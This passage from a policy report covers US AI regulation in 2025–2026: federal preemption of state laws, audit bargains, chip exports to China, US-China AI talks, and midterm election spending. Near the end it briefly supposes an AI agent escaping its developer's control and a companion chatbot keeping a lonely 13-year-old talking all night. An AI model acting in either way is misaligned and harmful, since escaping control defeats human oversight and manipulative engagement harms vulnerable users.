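Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would come with a quick hearing and court review. Anthropic instead sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate. It got the models back in less than three weeks, possibly faster than through a lawsuit, but it also made promises that no law required. A smaller developer with fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer.

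Private negotiations also make it easier for officials to reward friends and punish enemies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. The June case began with a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. Rasser thinks the current system lets unproven corporate claims determine public decisions. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency that would apply the same process to every developer.

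Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point, since a detailed rule can go out of date within months. But BIS has also used its discretion to do very little about foreign companies. As of July, it had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global.

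## What do the parties still disagree about?

Each party is split over whether federal law should override state AI laws, whether the president may loosen chip controls in exchange for concessions from China, whether AI development should slow down, and which harms to address first. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress and strengthened the supporters of state laws. The elections had less effect on chip policy, because many Republicans already wanted tighter rules than Trump did.

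### Washington or the states

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed withholding broadband money from states that passed AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the provision. Blackburn said it would let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Reason. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the provision.

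Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order made exceptions for some subjects, including child safety.

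A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued. But lawsuits and threats to funding can still pressure a state. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements.

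The administration has even opposed a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the bill.

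The best argument for preemption is that developers build a model in one state and people use it in all 50. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

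Schruers's argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt small companies. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

### Why some supporters of audits reject the bargain

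Under the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, developers would accept audits in exchange for a three-year federal override of state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. They feared that technology companies would use it to get other state laws struck down in court.

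At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The federal timetable supports his point. If a three-year freeze on state regulation and the FRONTIER Act had both begun on 1 January 2027, the first report from a licensed verifier might not have arrived until April 2029. By then, states would have stood aside for 27 of the 36 months without knowing how well the new system worked.

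The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules to protect minors and rules for businesses that use AI, but they could not add tougher audits than the federal ones. It is unclear whether the Illinois audits would count as "new", since the state passed its law in 2026 but the audits start in 2028.

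On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would stay in force if it protected people more than the federal one. Butler likewise wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

A federal minimum that states could exceed would create its own disputes. Suppose a state requires one audit a year and publishes the full report, while federal law requires two a year and publishes a summary. It isn't obvious which law protects people more, and a developer could go to court over that question. Industry would also lose much of the uniformity that made audits worth accepting.

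Congress and the states may be able to divide AI regulation differently. In November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to handle national and international risks and let states govern how people use AI in areas states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. That division would give Congress a strong claim to frontier audits, though states that had already passed audit laws might not want to give them up.

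### Is a chip control something to trade?

Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in January 2026 that the administration was using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China", Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, calls giving China any advantage in AI "nonsensical". Senator Jim Banks wants a "red line" against ever sending China American AI chips, according to his office's *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026).

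Their strongest argument is that China can go back on its side of such a trade next year, by raising a tariff again or no longer buying soybeans, but the United States can't take back a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre.

The best argument for trading away export controls is that China can hurt the United States too. In 2025, the United States lifted controls on chip-design software to regain access to rare earth magnets. American weapons makers need the magnets, so the deal helped security as well as trade. A government that could never lift a control would have had less to offer. The danger is that China learns to cut off magnets whenever it wants a control removed.

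Sacks and Huang would favour selling chips to China even if it offered nothing in return, because they think the sales keep China dependent on American technology. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* points out that chip exports divide people who otherwise agree about AI. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks, are friendly to the AI industry but oppose the sales. Dean Ball has called for tighter controls and mandatory audits, so the magazine describes him poorly by counting him among the optimists who want few rules.

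Trump is between these positions. He has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips out of China, according to Eastland, but he has allowed sales of the older H200. He and Banks therefore agree that some chips should be off limits to China but disagree about which ones and who may change the list.

Defenders of presidential control say a negotiator must be able to make and keep an offer without waiting for Congress. Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act think presidents have used this freedom badly. Trump gave them another reason to think so in November, when he lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive. Five Democratic senators said Americans deserved to know why he had intervened.

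The defence bill may settle the question only temporarily. According to Lau and colleagues, a November revision of the OVERWATCH Act would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips. By early December, Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months. If that ban began in January 2027 and lasted only 18 months, it would expire in July 2028, while Trump was still president.

### Which harms come first?

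Republicans who worry about AI often worry about different things. Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah belong to a group The American Conservative calls sceptics, who are most concerned about children, workers and the power of technology companies. Sacks is one of the optimists. Most elected Republicans are between the two groups, generally friendly to business but willing to make small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity.

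Democrats are also divided. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Jimmy Panetta of California instead emphasises innovation and competitiveness. Butler says voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance and data centres.

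More lawmakers agree on children's safety than on most subjects. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, has eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors. Its supporters can point to families who are already suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. The case for putting catastrophic risk first is that courts can compensate victims of many smaller harms and order a company to change its product, but they can do little after an engineered disease has spread.

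This choice affects what an audit covers. For catastrophic risk, Larkspur's auditor would test whether the model helps with weapons and check who can copy its weights. For children's safety, the auditor would focus on the finished chatbot, checking how Larkspur estimates a user's age and studying conversations that last for weeks, since a chatbot can answer every question acceptably and still keep a lonely 13-year-old talking all night. Small companies, which the FRONTIER Act's size limits would exclude, also make companion chatbots.

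To check for bias, an auditor would need data from the businesses that use the model. Suppose an employer uses Larkspur's model to choose whom to interview, and it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's, and American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Larkspur might never see these results, so auditing Larkspur alone would miss the problem.

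The government needs employment records to count the jobs a model has destroyed, because it can't learn this by testing the model. A bill from Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require public companies to report AI-related job losses every quarter. An audit of surveillance would similarly have to examine the police force or agency using the system.

A law can cover more than one of these harms. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to have a public safety plan, and a child protection plan for any of their chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. But each added harm requires different experts and evidence. Schruers says lawmakers should first decide what an audit measures and against what standard. That is good advice, although Schruers is a lobbyist whose members might prefer a long delay.

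### Should development slow down?

Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called it "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He resists new guardrails mainly to preserve the American lead.

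Some people building AI want to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

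Developers know best how far safeguards lag behind their models, and slower progress would keep an auditor's findings current for longer. Developers also stand to gain from an agreed pace, which could protect today's leaders from faster rivals. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, which is why Amodei wants coordination.

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Audits don't require either step, so people who expect AI to do a great deal of good can support audits while opposing a pause.

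The idea of a race with China makes any slowdown harder to defend. Republicans have used it to argue for fewer regulations, faster permits and more coal power, while Democrats have used it to attack chip sales. Khawam told Mollenkamp that the race is real but that each policy should be judged on its own merits. Banks and Mast describe the race as "indefinite". If they are right, anyone who wants to win first and deal with safety later may never get to the safety work.

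### Talking to China while withholding chips

In September Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", but the two governments' announcements otherwise match closely (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

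The United States can exchange warnings about AI incidents with China without selling it chips. Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War but kept a hotline to Moscow. A warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control is useful to both countries, whichever has more computing power.

Recent events suggest the policies can coexist. BIS issued its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November. The rule took effect on the 19th, the last day of the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi still met. Bessent, whose department had directed the rule, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the summit included that agreement, so it is hard to know what either country promised.

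The policies would conflict if Beijing demanded chips in return for cooperation, or if sharing test methods helped Chinese developers improve their models. A serious agreement to limit the pace of development would require each country to check how much computing power the other was using. Smuggled chips would make that harder, but the location checks that Congress wants could help.

### What voters want

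In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans said they were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters in the same election called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

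These answers don't show what voters want Congress to do. Someone worried about AI may want an auditor to inspect OpenAI, or may only want a lower electricity bill. Fiefia says public support for mandatory audits appears strong, but he gives no figures. Support for chip controls is even harder to infer. In a spring 2025 RAND survey, 37% of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical", but people who want to keep that lead disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts it.

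Restrictions on data centres have the clearest support of any specific measure, and 43 cities voted for them. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. Voters did not clearly trust either party on AI. In an NBC News poll from February and March, 20% thought Republicans would handle it well, 19% chose Democrats and 33% said neither.

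### What AI money bought

People in the AI industry paid for both sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Brockman's donations are awkward for OpenAI, which says it is lobbying for mandatory safety requirements.

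NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, with two races undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence.

The groups' biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York lawmaker behind the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

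Crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races that news organisations called, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Much of the groups' money came from the crypto industry, so the losses are weak evidence about AI policy. Winning candidates don't always do what donors want, either. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

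### What the elections changed

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and their Senate majority. Two new House members, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, helped write their states' AI laws. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. They are likely to resist a federal law that cancels stronger state laws. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act already reflects the change in power.

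The new majority has not agreed on who will write AI legislation. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House committee, but some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees want to keep AI legislation in those committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that an AI law will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. His group can therefore achieve much of what it wants by helping to block legislation. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

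States may therefore act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, which Republicans still run, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, and lawmakers are considering mandatory audits.
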